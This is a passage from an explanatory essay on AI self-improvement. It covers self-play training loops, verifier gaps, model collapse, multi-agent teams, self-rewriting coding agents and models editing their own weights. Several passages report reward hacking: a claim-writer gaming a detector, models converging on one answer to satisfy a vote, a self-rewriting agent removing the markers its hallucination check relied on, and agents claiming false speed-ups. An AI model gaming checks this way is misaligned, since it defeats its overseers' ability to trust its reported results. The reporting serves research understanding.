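Gains also levelled off early in work on self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers to existing problems. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports the mathematics scores of two models over repeated rounds. By the third round, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had improved from 37.1 to 40.3 and a 7-billion-parameter model from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought almost no improvement or made the models worse. The training used neither a proposer nor an outside verifier, so this is weak evidence about systems like Absolute Zero, which have both.

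Data from people also still helps to supply tasks. Yu and colleagues asked several leading models to write 1,000 requests each without examples, and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, had an estimated 12 kinds. When the researchers drew examples from 175 existing instructions, the highest estimate rose to 29.

Their survey found that most studies deal with areas such as code and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Some systems loosen this requirement. R-Zero, for example, treats the solver's most common answer as correct. For an essay or a research proposal, researchers usually use a model as the judge instead, but Yu and colleagues found that such judges are easy to mislead. They gave nine models 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could distract from quality. The judges' average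 accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, about as good as guessing. With a written list of criteria for each comparison, it rose to between 64% and 84%, which still leaves many errors that a model could learn to exploit.

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a proposer can find such errors. One copy of a model writes claims that a given document doesn't support, and another learns to detect them. The first copy received a higher reward when the detector struggled, so it could score well by writing true claims, which the detector correctly didn't flag. The researchers then required each claim either to leave out the known correct answer or to mention a name that wasn't in the document. The model began giving empty answers and refusals, which also left out the correct answer, so the researchers penalized those. They report that, with these safeguards, a small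 model could match or beat much more advanced ones at detecting unsupported claims. Self-play can therefore work without a ready-made verifier, but people had to label the first examples and keep closing loopholes.

Apart from the 70-billion-parameter model that graded its own answers, the language models in these experiments had 32 billion parameters or fewer, which is small compared with the leading models. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported using a related method on a much larger model, Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Kimi K2 ranked its own answers to open-ended requests using written criteria, and results from tasks with checkable answers helped keep its judgments accurate. This method is closer to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* than to Absolute Zero because it involves grading answers, not setting tasks.

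OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full accounts of how they train their best models, so any of them could have trained a proposer and a solver together without reporting it. It is also unclear from the small-model results whether the method would add much to a leading model, which has already had extensive reinforcement learning on human-written tasks.

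## What stops a language model from training itself without limit?

Language models that write their own problems and mark their own answers usually stop improving within a few rounds, and some end up worse than they started if training continues. A model that marks its own work can reward its own mistakes, and the next round then builds on them. AlphaGo Zero could keep improving for 40 days because the rules of Go determined who had won every game.

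### R-Zero, a loop without a verifier

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained two copies of a model to teach each other mathematics. One copy, the challenger, writes problems, and the other, the solver, tries to solve them. Unlike Absolute Zero, R-Zero has no code executor to check the answers, so the solver answers each problem ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Each round has three steps:

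1. The challenger practises writing problems while the solver stays fixed. It earns the most when half of the solver's answers agree, and less for problems worded like others in the same batch.
2. The challenger writes 8,000 problems. The system keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.
3. The solver trains on these problems, earning 1 when its answer matches the vote and 0 otherwise.

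Before the penalty for repetition, the challenger's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one. A problem on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1, seven earns 0.6 and ten earns nothing.

The table shows results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. For the second row, Google's Gemini judged which of the voted answers were right.

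| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on seven mathematics benchmarks | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Share of voted answers that were right | | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |

Three rounds of training brought the model within a point of a copy trained on human-labelled problems. Most of that gain came in the first round, and the fourth round erased nearly half of it.

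The labels got worse partly because the challenger was writing harder problems, as intended. The solver from round 1 got 59% of that round's problems right, but only 47% of those from round 3. A separate check with GPT-4o found higher label accuracy, but it also fell, from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

### When does a vote help?

The table shows how often the majority answer is right if a model answers a problem several times and every wrong attempt gives the same answer. The numbers of attempts are odd to avoid ties.

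| Chance that one attempt is right | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 9 attempts | 10% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 90% |
| Majority of 99 attempts | under 0.01% | 2% | 50% | 98% | over 99.99% |

Training on the majority vote reinforces the answer the model already gives most often. If the model starts out right 60% of the time, the vote is usually right, so training makes the right answer more common and the next vote more reliable. If it starts at 40%, training makes the wrong answer more common. R-Zero is particularly at risk because it rewards the challenger for finding problems that split the solver's votes.

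This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts at one problem are independent, since each is a separate random draw from the model. But they all share the model's misconceptions, so its chance of success varies from problem to problem. A model that is right 60% of the time overall might solve 60% of problems on every attempt and never solve the rest, and then voting adds nothing. If the wrong answers to a problem differ from one another, though, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

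Wrong labels explain only part of the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters started to get worse after round 1, when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% of its labels were right. The problems were also declining in quality.

### Bad questions and repeated questions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), two of whom had helped build R-Zero, ran it for ten rounds in *Questioning the Questions*. The 4-billion-parameter model's score peaked at 49.1 in round 3 and fell to 34.6 by round 10, well below its 46.2 before R-Zero training. They measured a higher starting score than the original paper had, so R-Zero's best gain in their tests was only about 3 points.

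Huang and colleagues then had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check samples of the problems. In round 1, 76.5% made sense, but by round 5 only 39.5% did. The rest had missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous wording. After the filter in step 2, only 28% of the round 5 problems made sense, although the researchers had expected the filter to remove many of the flawed ones. This is probably because the filter selects problems that split the solver's votes, and problems with missing conditions tend to do that.

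To test whether flawed problems mattered, Li and colleagues trained one solver on 1,273 problems, of which 507 were flawed, and another on the same set with the 507 repaired. The solver trained on the repaired set ended with a score of 49.9, compared with 46.5 for the other, so flawed problems account for part of the lost performance.

The challenger also increasingly repeated a few types of problems. The five most common types made up 17% of the training problems in round 1 and 69% in round 5. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so the challenger could avoid the penalty by changing the notation or the numbers.

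Li and colleagues' system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject flawed problems. A frozen copy of the original model also compares the new problems with each other, and the challenger earns no reward for repeating a type. R-Quest avoided the collapse over ten rounds but still plateaued, reaching 51.6 within the first five rounds and finishing at 51.9. It also needed labels from GPT-5.6-Sol to teach the solver to recognize flawed problems, so it did not improve entirely on its own.

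Results from other systems are mixed. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a model wrote its problems freely, and people who checked its voted answers found that accuracy fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds. By contrast, *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that labels became more accurate over three rounds as the model moved from easier problems to harder ones. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that works with images and text rose from 50.7% to 56.6% on visual mathematics and was still improving in its fifth round. Five rounds is a short run, but these results suggest that the decline in R-Zero isn't inevitable.

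### The gap between writing and checking

A model can gain from marking its own work only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a quantity that they could measure, the generation–verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

The model f writes the answers, and J(f) is its average score. The model g grades the answers, and f[w(û_g)] is f's answers weighted by those grades, for example by discarding every answer that g rejects. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. The relative gap is the gain on each question divided by the room left for improvement.

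For example, suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right and, when grading them, accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The accepted right answers make up 32% of all its answers and the accepted wrong ones make up 24%, so 57% of the accepted answers are right. Compared with the original 40%, the gap is 17 points. A model that learned to imitate its accepted answers perfectly would start the next round at 57%.

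Progress after the first round depends on which mistakes the grader misses. If it kept catching 60% of wrong answers, the score would rise to 73% in the second round and 84% in the third. But if it always misses the same kinds of mistake, those are the only wrong answers left after one round, and further grading adds nothing.

Real models seem closer to the second case. Song and colleagues ran several rounds of self-training with four Qwen models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. The gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, and the larger models took no longer than the smaller ones.

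The gap in a single round did depend on model size. Several small models, including one with 7 billion parameters, had no gap under nearly every grading method, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models that reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of training compute. Larger models may therefore have more to gain from self-training, even if the gains stop after the same number of rounds.

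The task mattered as well:

| Task | Model size | Right before grading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 7 billion | 29.1% | under 1 point |
| Trivia questions | 72 billion | 41.5% | under 1 point |
| Small sudoku puzzles | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| Small sudoku puzzles | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either, so it has little to gain from checking its own trivia answers. Only the largest models benefited from checking their own Sudoku solutions, even though a solution is much easier to check than to find. An answer that is easy to check in theory may therefore still be too hard for a particular model to check.

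### Sharpening what the model could already do

In information theory, the data-processing inequality implies that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. A model that trains only on its own output therefore can't learn anything about the world that it didn't already contain. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues (2024) argue that it can still get better because it contains knowledge that it can't easily use, and self-training makes this knowledge easier to reach. They call this sharpening.

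It is easy to calculate the probability a language model gives to a complete answer, but finding the most likely answer can take an enormous search. Suppose a model starts its answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it splits evenly between two endings, while after "B" it always continues the same way. The answer that starts with "B" is the most likely one, at 40% against 30% for each of the others. But a model that always picks the most likely next word will start with "A" and miss it.

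Audrey Huang and colleagues had models write 50 answers to each question and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat picking the most likely word at each step. Training a model on the chosen answers then built much of the benefit into its weights. This is distillation, as in AlphaGo Zero, but without real game results to correct the model.

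Sharpening needs the model to produce good answers some of the time, a condition that Audrey Huang and colleagues call coverage. A model that gives a good answer once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly give one in about 3,000 attempts, but if the rate is once in a trillion, no realistic amount of sampling will help. Huang and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning can get around this requirement in some cases by exploring unusual answers.

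### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning with a reliable verifier might also do no more than sharpen. Yang Yue and colleagues made the case for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They used a test called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving a problem is

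$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A hypothetical base model solves each problem in a set 10% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves 70% of the problems in three out of five attempts, but never solves the other 30%.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 42% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts at each, but fewer when given many. This pattern held in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained model is therefore far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Distillation from a stronger teacher did add new ones.

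Critics replied that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues at Microsoft counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. On that measure, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models on difficult mathematics, even when both had many attempts at each problem.

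In the 2025 paper *ProRL*, researchers at NVIDIA argued that most training runs had been too short to show new abilities. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. It improved most on tasks where the original was weakest. In mathematics, which the original already did fairly well, the researchers often found the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had described. Fang Wu and colleagues later examined the ProRL model and concluded that it had lost access to more correct solutions than it had gained.

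In a more controlled experiment, also in 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two of them. The model could then combine more than two, which it had not practised. Imitating worked examples of the same combinations didn't have this effect.

In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether reinforcement learning can give a language model abilities that its base model lacks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems by difficulty can do this. The evidence so far suggests that short training runs mostly sharpen existing skills, and that longer runs can build new skills out of old ones if the model succeeds often enough during training to earn some reward.

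Reinforcement learning isn't always limited to sharpening abilities a model already has. AlphaGo Zero's initial random network wouldn't have beaten a professional Go player in any realistic number of attempts, but each round of training made slightly better play common enough for the next round to build on. To improve in the same way, a language model needs a series of problems in which solving each one puts the next within reach.

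### Model collapse and the loss of variety

A model's output is less varied than the data it learned from, so training on that output can lose information for good. Suppose 1% of a set of texts mention some rare subject, and a new model learns from a sample of 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the subject. In that case, the new model never learns about it, and neither does any model trained on its output.

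Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models degrade when each is trained on the previous one's output, a process they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on replacement articles written by the one before it. The models first lost rare content and eventually produced repetitive nonsense. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, the damage was much smaller.

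Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers rarely throw away their old data. In their experiments with text, images and molecules, models got worse when synthetic data replaced the real data in each generation, but not when it was added to all the earlier data. For linear regression, a simple kind of model, they proved that the error grows with every generation if the data is replaced, but stays below about 1.64 times its starting value if the data accumulates.

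Keeping the old data therefore prevents this form of model collapse, but it does not improve the model. Model collapse also applies less directly to systems that check what they generate, since a proof that passes a proof checker is correct even if a model wrote it. Huang and colleagues suspect that something similar to collapse contributed to R-Zero's decline, because its solver trained only on new problems that the system generated. In line with this explanation, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's challenger a few human-written problems as examples and mixes human-written problems into the solver's training.

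More variety isn't always better, though. When Li and colleagues made R-Quest's check for repeated problem types twice as strict, the problems became more varied but the solver did worse. The stricter check may have removed harder versions of familiar problems, which are useful practice.

### Learning to please a copy

A judge that is a copy of the model it grades tends to miss the same mistakes and grade too generously. When Song and colleagues asked models to grade their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Huang and colleagues tested a version of R-Zero in which one model was both challenger and solver. The answers it chose by vote were less accurate from the start than those of the two-model version (63% against 71%), and its score peaked after one round.

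With enough training, a model can learn to satisfy such a judge without solving the problem. In 2025, Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues rewarded models for answers that matched their own majority vote, as R-Zero does, but on existing mathematics problems. Scores rose at first, in some cases about as much as with correct labels. Later the models learned to give the same final answer to unrelated questions, which made their reward almost perfect while their accuracy collapsed.

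*J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge in the same loop as the challenger and the solver. This could keep the judge from falling behind them, but a judge that learns only from the other two has no independent way to detect errors that all three share.

### Conditions for improving without limit

In his 2024 paper *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind argued that an agent in a closed system, one that receives nothing from outside, could master any ability, far beyond its starting data, if it met three conditions. Its feedback has to be informative and match what an outside observer would want, its experience has to be broad enough, and it needs enough capacity and compute.

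Schaul treated scale as a problem that time would solve and concentrated on feedback and coverage. R-Zero fell short on both, since its labels became less accurate and its problems narrowed to a few types. Schaul proposed that agents play many different language games, each with its own scoring method. This would help with coverage, but someone or something would still have to decide which games are worth playing, and he accepted that feedback in a closed system could gradually drift away from what people want.

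*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) adds the condition that each round must produce more information that the next model can learn. A loop can generate endless new problems without doing this. A million random digits contain a lot of information, but a model can't learn to predict them. The rules of Go contain very little, but a network can keep learning for weeks from the games they produce because it can't work out all the consequences of the rules in advance. To keep learnable information growing, the paper recommends making the model larger or letting it think for longer as training goes on, and bringing in new material from outside.

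Improvement through self-play is consistent with the data-processing inequality. In principle, the rules of Go already determine perfect play, so AlphaGo Zero learned nothing about Go that the rules didn't imply. It used compute to turn those implications into skill. A language model could do the same with mathematics and much of programming, where the right answers follow from definitions it already has.

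Self-training can't teach a language model facts that don't follow from what it already knows. For example, a model can't learn how a new drug affects the liver this way, however much it trains. This limit holds in principle for models of any size. A closed system also can't detect a false belief that is consistent with everything else in the system.

Most of the plateaus in these experiments have less fundamental causes. R-Zero's labels went wrong because it chose them by vote, although a program could have checked the answers to many mathematics problems. *RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model to find places in satellite images. The model had almost stopped improving by its sixth round on a fixed set of data, but it improved again when given more. Better verifiers and wider data can therefore extend a training loop, though both come from outside the model. In AI research, experiments naturally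 provide such feedback, since they can show that a model's idea is wrong even when every copy of the model agrees with it.

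## Can a team of copies, or a line of rewritten versions, outdo the original agent?

Both a team of copies and a line of rewritten versions can outdo the original agent on some tasks. A team tends to do better than a single agent when the work splits into independent parts, and worse when each step depends on the one before. Agents that rewrite their own code have more than doubled their scores on programming tests. There is much less evidence that the rewritten versions are also better at rewriting, which recursive self-improvement requires.

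### How copies pool what they learn

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that digital minds can share knowledge in a way that people can't. Thousands of copies of one network can each study different data and then pool what they have learned by sharing changes to their weights. No two brains have the same connections, so people have to put their knowledge into words, and a sentence carries far less information than a change to billions of weights.

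Copies pool their learning by averaging. Each of n copies starts with the same weights w, works through its own share of the data and calculates a gradient g, the direction in which changing the weights would increase its errors fastest. The training system averages the gradients and moves every copy's weights the opposite way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

Here η is the step size. After the step, the copies are identical again, and each has benefited from data that only the others saw. OpenAI Five learned from its huge batches of Dota 2 experience this way.

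Extra copies speed this up only to a point, because averaging over more data makes each step more accurate but doesn't replace the steps that have to follow it. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2018 that the number of steps needed is roughly

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_c}{B}\right)$$

where B is the amount of data per step, S_min is the smallest number of steps that could ever be enough, and B_c depends on the task. When B equals B_c, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. Ten times as many copies would cut that to 1.1 times the minimum, so training would finish less than twice as fast. B_c was far larger for Dota 2 than for simple image recognition, so hard tasks can make use of more copies.

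Teams of language-model agents usually don't pool their learning like this. Each copy's weights stay fixed while it works, and the copies share what they find by writing messages, as people do.

### When does a team beat a single agent?

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n agents each estimate some quantity, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. Averaging their estimates then reduces the error as much as averaging this many fully independent agents would:

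$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0.5, four copies are worth 1.6 independent agents and a hundred are worth just under two, and adding more copies can never push the total past two. Giving the copies different information or different jobs can lower ρ, but it won't remove a blind spot that every copy shares, like KataGo's.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

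- **Isolated:** the copies work alone, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Coordinated:** a coordinator divides up the task and checks the results.
- **Debating:** all the copies exchange messages over several rounds until they agree.
- **Mixed:** a coordinator runs the team, but the copies can also message each other.

The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions, and a single agent could take about as many steps as a whole team. The table shows how much the average score changed relative to the single agent's.

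| Task | Single agent's score | Isolated copies | Coordinated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

Debating teams gained the most on web research (9%) and office tasks (6%). Across all tasks and arrangements, the average effect of using a team was almost zero.

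Financial analysis suits a team because one copy can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. The Minecraft tasks don't divide into separate parts like these. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one copy to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup takes an instant and every copy could already see the inventory. The messages between them took up steps that the third copy could have used for crafting.

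Teams also needed more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than a single agent to perform equally well, ranging from 1.6 times as many for isolated copies to 6.2 times as many for mixed teams.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17-fold in isolated teams and about fourfold in coordinated ones. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. After the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, this measure of error growth didn't significantly predict performance.

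Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task set. If that holds generally, a team of copies gains less on any given task as the underlying model improves, and has to move to harder tasks to remain worthwhile. But the threshold comes from a statistical model that explained only about 37% of the variation in new cases. The command-line results also show that a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee a gain from using a team. That benchmark and the software one used only 20 tasks each, so small differences on them mean little.

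*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied team size in software development. In its experiments, the number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept growing. The team size with the fewest tokens per agent does not necessarily produce the best software.

### A test for recursion

Rewriting an agent, unlike adding copies, changes the agent itself, and the new version could be better at its task, at making further changes, or at both. An improvement loop is recursive if it improves its own ability to improve. Researchers can test for this by giving an earlier and a later version the same agent to improve, with the same compute and number of attempts, and checking whether the later version reliably produces the better result.

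A rising score on programming tasks can't settle this, because a fixed improver could also raise scores, as AlphaGo Zero's training algorithm did in Go. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the subject, called passing the test "ignition" and found insufficient public evidence, as of September 2026, that any system had passed. Passing wouldn't prove that progress was accelerating, because further improvements might also become harder to find.

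### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change was beneficial. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system improves a coding agent by rewriting its scaffold, the code, prompts and tools around a language model that turn it into an agent. The model itself doesn't change. Each round has four steps:

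1. **The archive.** The system keeps a collection of agents. At the start, this contains a single agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files.
2. **The choice of parent.** The system picks an agent to modify. Agents with higher scores are more likely to come up, and those that already have many offspring are less likely. Every agent keeps some chance.
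3. **The self-edit.** The parent examines the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
4. **The test.** The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks to show that it can still edit code, then 50 more if it can. On SWE-bench Verified, only agents that solve over 40% of these and rank in the top two go on to 200 tasks. The system discards agents that can no longer edit code and adds the rest to the archive, including those that score worse than their parents.

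Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt. These were sensible changes, much like those human engineers make. On SWE-bench, the best agent performed about as well as the leading open-source agent but worse than the best commercial systems.

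The changes also helped in other settings. When both scaffolds ran on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained less, scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench compared with the original's 20.0%.

Two comparison runs tested whether the archive and the self-modification mattered. In one, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad edit made later progress harder. In the other, the original agent made all the modifications, however good its descendants became. This run improved at first and then slowed, reaching 39.0% on SWE-bench, according to the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*.

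The 11-point gap between 39.0% and 50.0% is among the best evidence that rewritten agents can be better at rewriting than the original. The evidence is incomplete because the two runs had the same number of rounds but not necessarily the same compute. An evolved agent that makes several attempts at each edit probably uses more compute per edit than the original would. Each score also has a standard error of about 3.5 points on 200 tasks.

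The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model usage fees. With two rounds running at a time, each new version took about eight hours, compared with about 22 minutes for a round of AlphaGo Zero's training. People set the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the system couldn't change them.

The goal of a smaller experiment was to stop the agent from making things up, such as claiming to have run tests it hadn't. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the system sometimes got around the check for this fault without fixing the fault. One version removed the markers the check relied on. The same thing could happen in the main loop wherever a benchmark has a weakness, and later versions would inherit the trick.

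Other systems address some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its whole line of descendants performs. That measure is closer to what recursion requires than the agent's own score. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents go further by letting the system edit its procedure for making modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

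### AlphaEvolve speeds up its own model's training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also evolves programs, but it doesn't rewrite itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem. A language model modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists engineering problems that DeepMind has applied it to, including data-centre scheduling and circuit design.

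One of those problems was the training of Gemini, the model that AlphaEvolve runs on. AlphaEvolve made an important piece of matrix-multiplication code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. These figures imply that the code took only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. To keep speeding up training, AlphaEvolve has to keep finding new inefficiencies.

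AlphaEvolve has therefore contributed to its own successor, but DeepMind hasn't published a test of recursion, which would compare the improvements AlphaEvolve finds using a newer Gemini with those it finds using an older one. AlphaEvolve also needs a lot of human help. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

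### AIDE²

AIDE, a research agent from the start-up Weco, solves machine-learning problems by writing many candidate programs, testing them and building on the best. In July 2026 Weco introduced AIDE², which AI Engineer describes as an outer agent that rewrites the code of an inner research agent. The inner agent then attempts tasks such as training models and speeding up code for graphics processors. Whether the new version is kept depends on its results.

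According to Weco's own report, as summarised by 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the system ran for eight days without human intervention and completed 100 rounds. It rejected about 90% of the proposed changes and kept seven successively better versions. On three benchmarks not used in the process, the result outperformed a version that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand for two years. Nobody had fully replicated these results independently by November 2026.

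Weco took more precautions against cheating than many earlier projects. The agents saw one set of scores, while a hidden set determined which versions were kept. Each test had a fixed compute budget, so a version couldn't win just by using more compute. Early versions had claimed many false speed-ups in the graphics-processor tasks. According to Huxiu's introduction, the hidden tests made such cheating less common but didn't eliminate it.

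Weco also put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop, which is close to the test for recursion. It reached good results sooner than the original had, but its best result was no better. Weco therefore claimed only that self-improvement had become more cost-effective than human engineering, not that the system had become a stronger improver. The result is mixed because the improved agent would be the better choice for only a few rounds, but the original would catch up with enough rounds.

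### Models that edit weights

Rewriting a scaffold does not change the model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training examples and instructions for updating its weights. Ordinary training then applied the updates, and an outer loop of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for updates that worked. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the share of successful updates rose from 20% to 72.5%, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷.

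This is a pass in a narrow sense, since the trained model was better at improving itself than the untrained one. But people designed the outer loop to teach this skill, and the model could not improve that loop. Testing each proposed update required a separate training run. Repeated updates could also make the model forget things it had learned.

In November 2026, two groups had models edit weights directly, without training. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post that GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights, raising that model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model had been repeating itself endlessly, and Astra found and weakened the cause. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Astra could not improve another small model that rarely had this problem. Because a strong model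 repaired a weak one, the experiment doesn't test whether a model can improve itself.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights. The model received its graded answers to practice problems and a workspace for running code on its weights, and it could run itself up to 20 times. The workspace blocked the usual training methods.

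In one session, the model noticed that most of its answers ran out of space, although 96% of those it finished were right. It compared its internal activity during 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers to find a direction u in which they differed. It then changed two weight matrices W in an early layer:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

This weakens by 5% whatever the matrix contributes along u. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

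Fan and colleagues then added a check on a separate set of practice problems before the model could submit an edit. The model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew from the other five. The three edits raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the smallest gain was not statistically significant. With the best edit, fewer answers ran out of space, so much of the gain probably came from getting the model to stop and answer.

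Every session started from the original weights, although the paper presents the sessions as a model that keeps getting better. The 6.6-point gain came from a single edit and did not build on the earlier gains. If nothing carried over between sessions, three different gains would still appear in rising order one time in six by chance. Fan and colleagues have not yet tested this system for recursion, because they leave letting an edited model edit itself again to future work.

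The paper does show that success at editing weights can depend on which model does the editing. Among smaller models from the same family, the one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise that broke them. The largest model could also repair a damaged copy of itself. After the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, the copy solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, and the copy then solved 33% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. This suggests that a more capable model can be better at improving models. But developers had made the larger model more capable through ordinary training, and its own edits haven't been shown to make it more capable still.

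### Who sets the challenges and does the testing?

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argued in 2018 that a self-modifying AI would not simply make itself superintelligent. In his view, intelligence grows only in response to suitable challenges, so a system needs harder problems as well as the ability to change itself. Every new design also needs thorough testing, which takes longer as the system becomes more complex.

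These experiments show the need for testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine saved time by giving its full test only to the most promising agents, and AIDE² rejected nine changes for every one that passed. New challenges may be easier to create in programming, where a proposer can plant harder bugs as the solver improves, but neither system set its own tests.

A researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) said that if an AI can't tell whether its output is good, the self-improvement loop may stop after the first round. A system judging the value of a new research direction would often have no ready-made benchmark, and might need to run a long experiment to find out whether its latest version was better.

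## Does fast progress in games tell us how fast general AI will advance?

Fast progress in games shows that an AI system can pass through the whole range of human skill within days at a task that suits self-play. It is much weaker evidence about how fast general AI will advance, because few important tasks suit self-play as well as Go does, and the game-playing programs did not get better at improving themselves.

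### The Yudkowsky–Hanson debate

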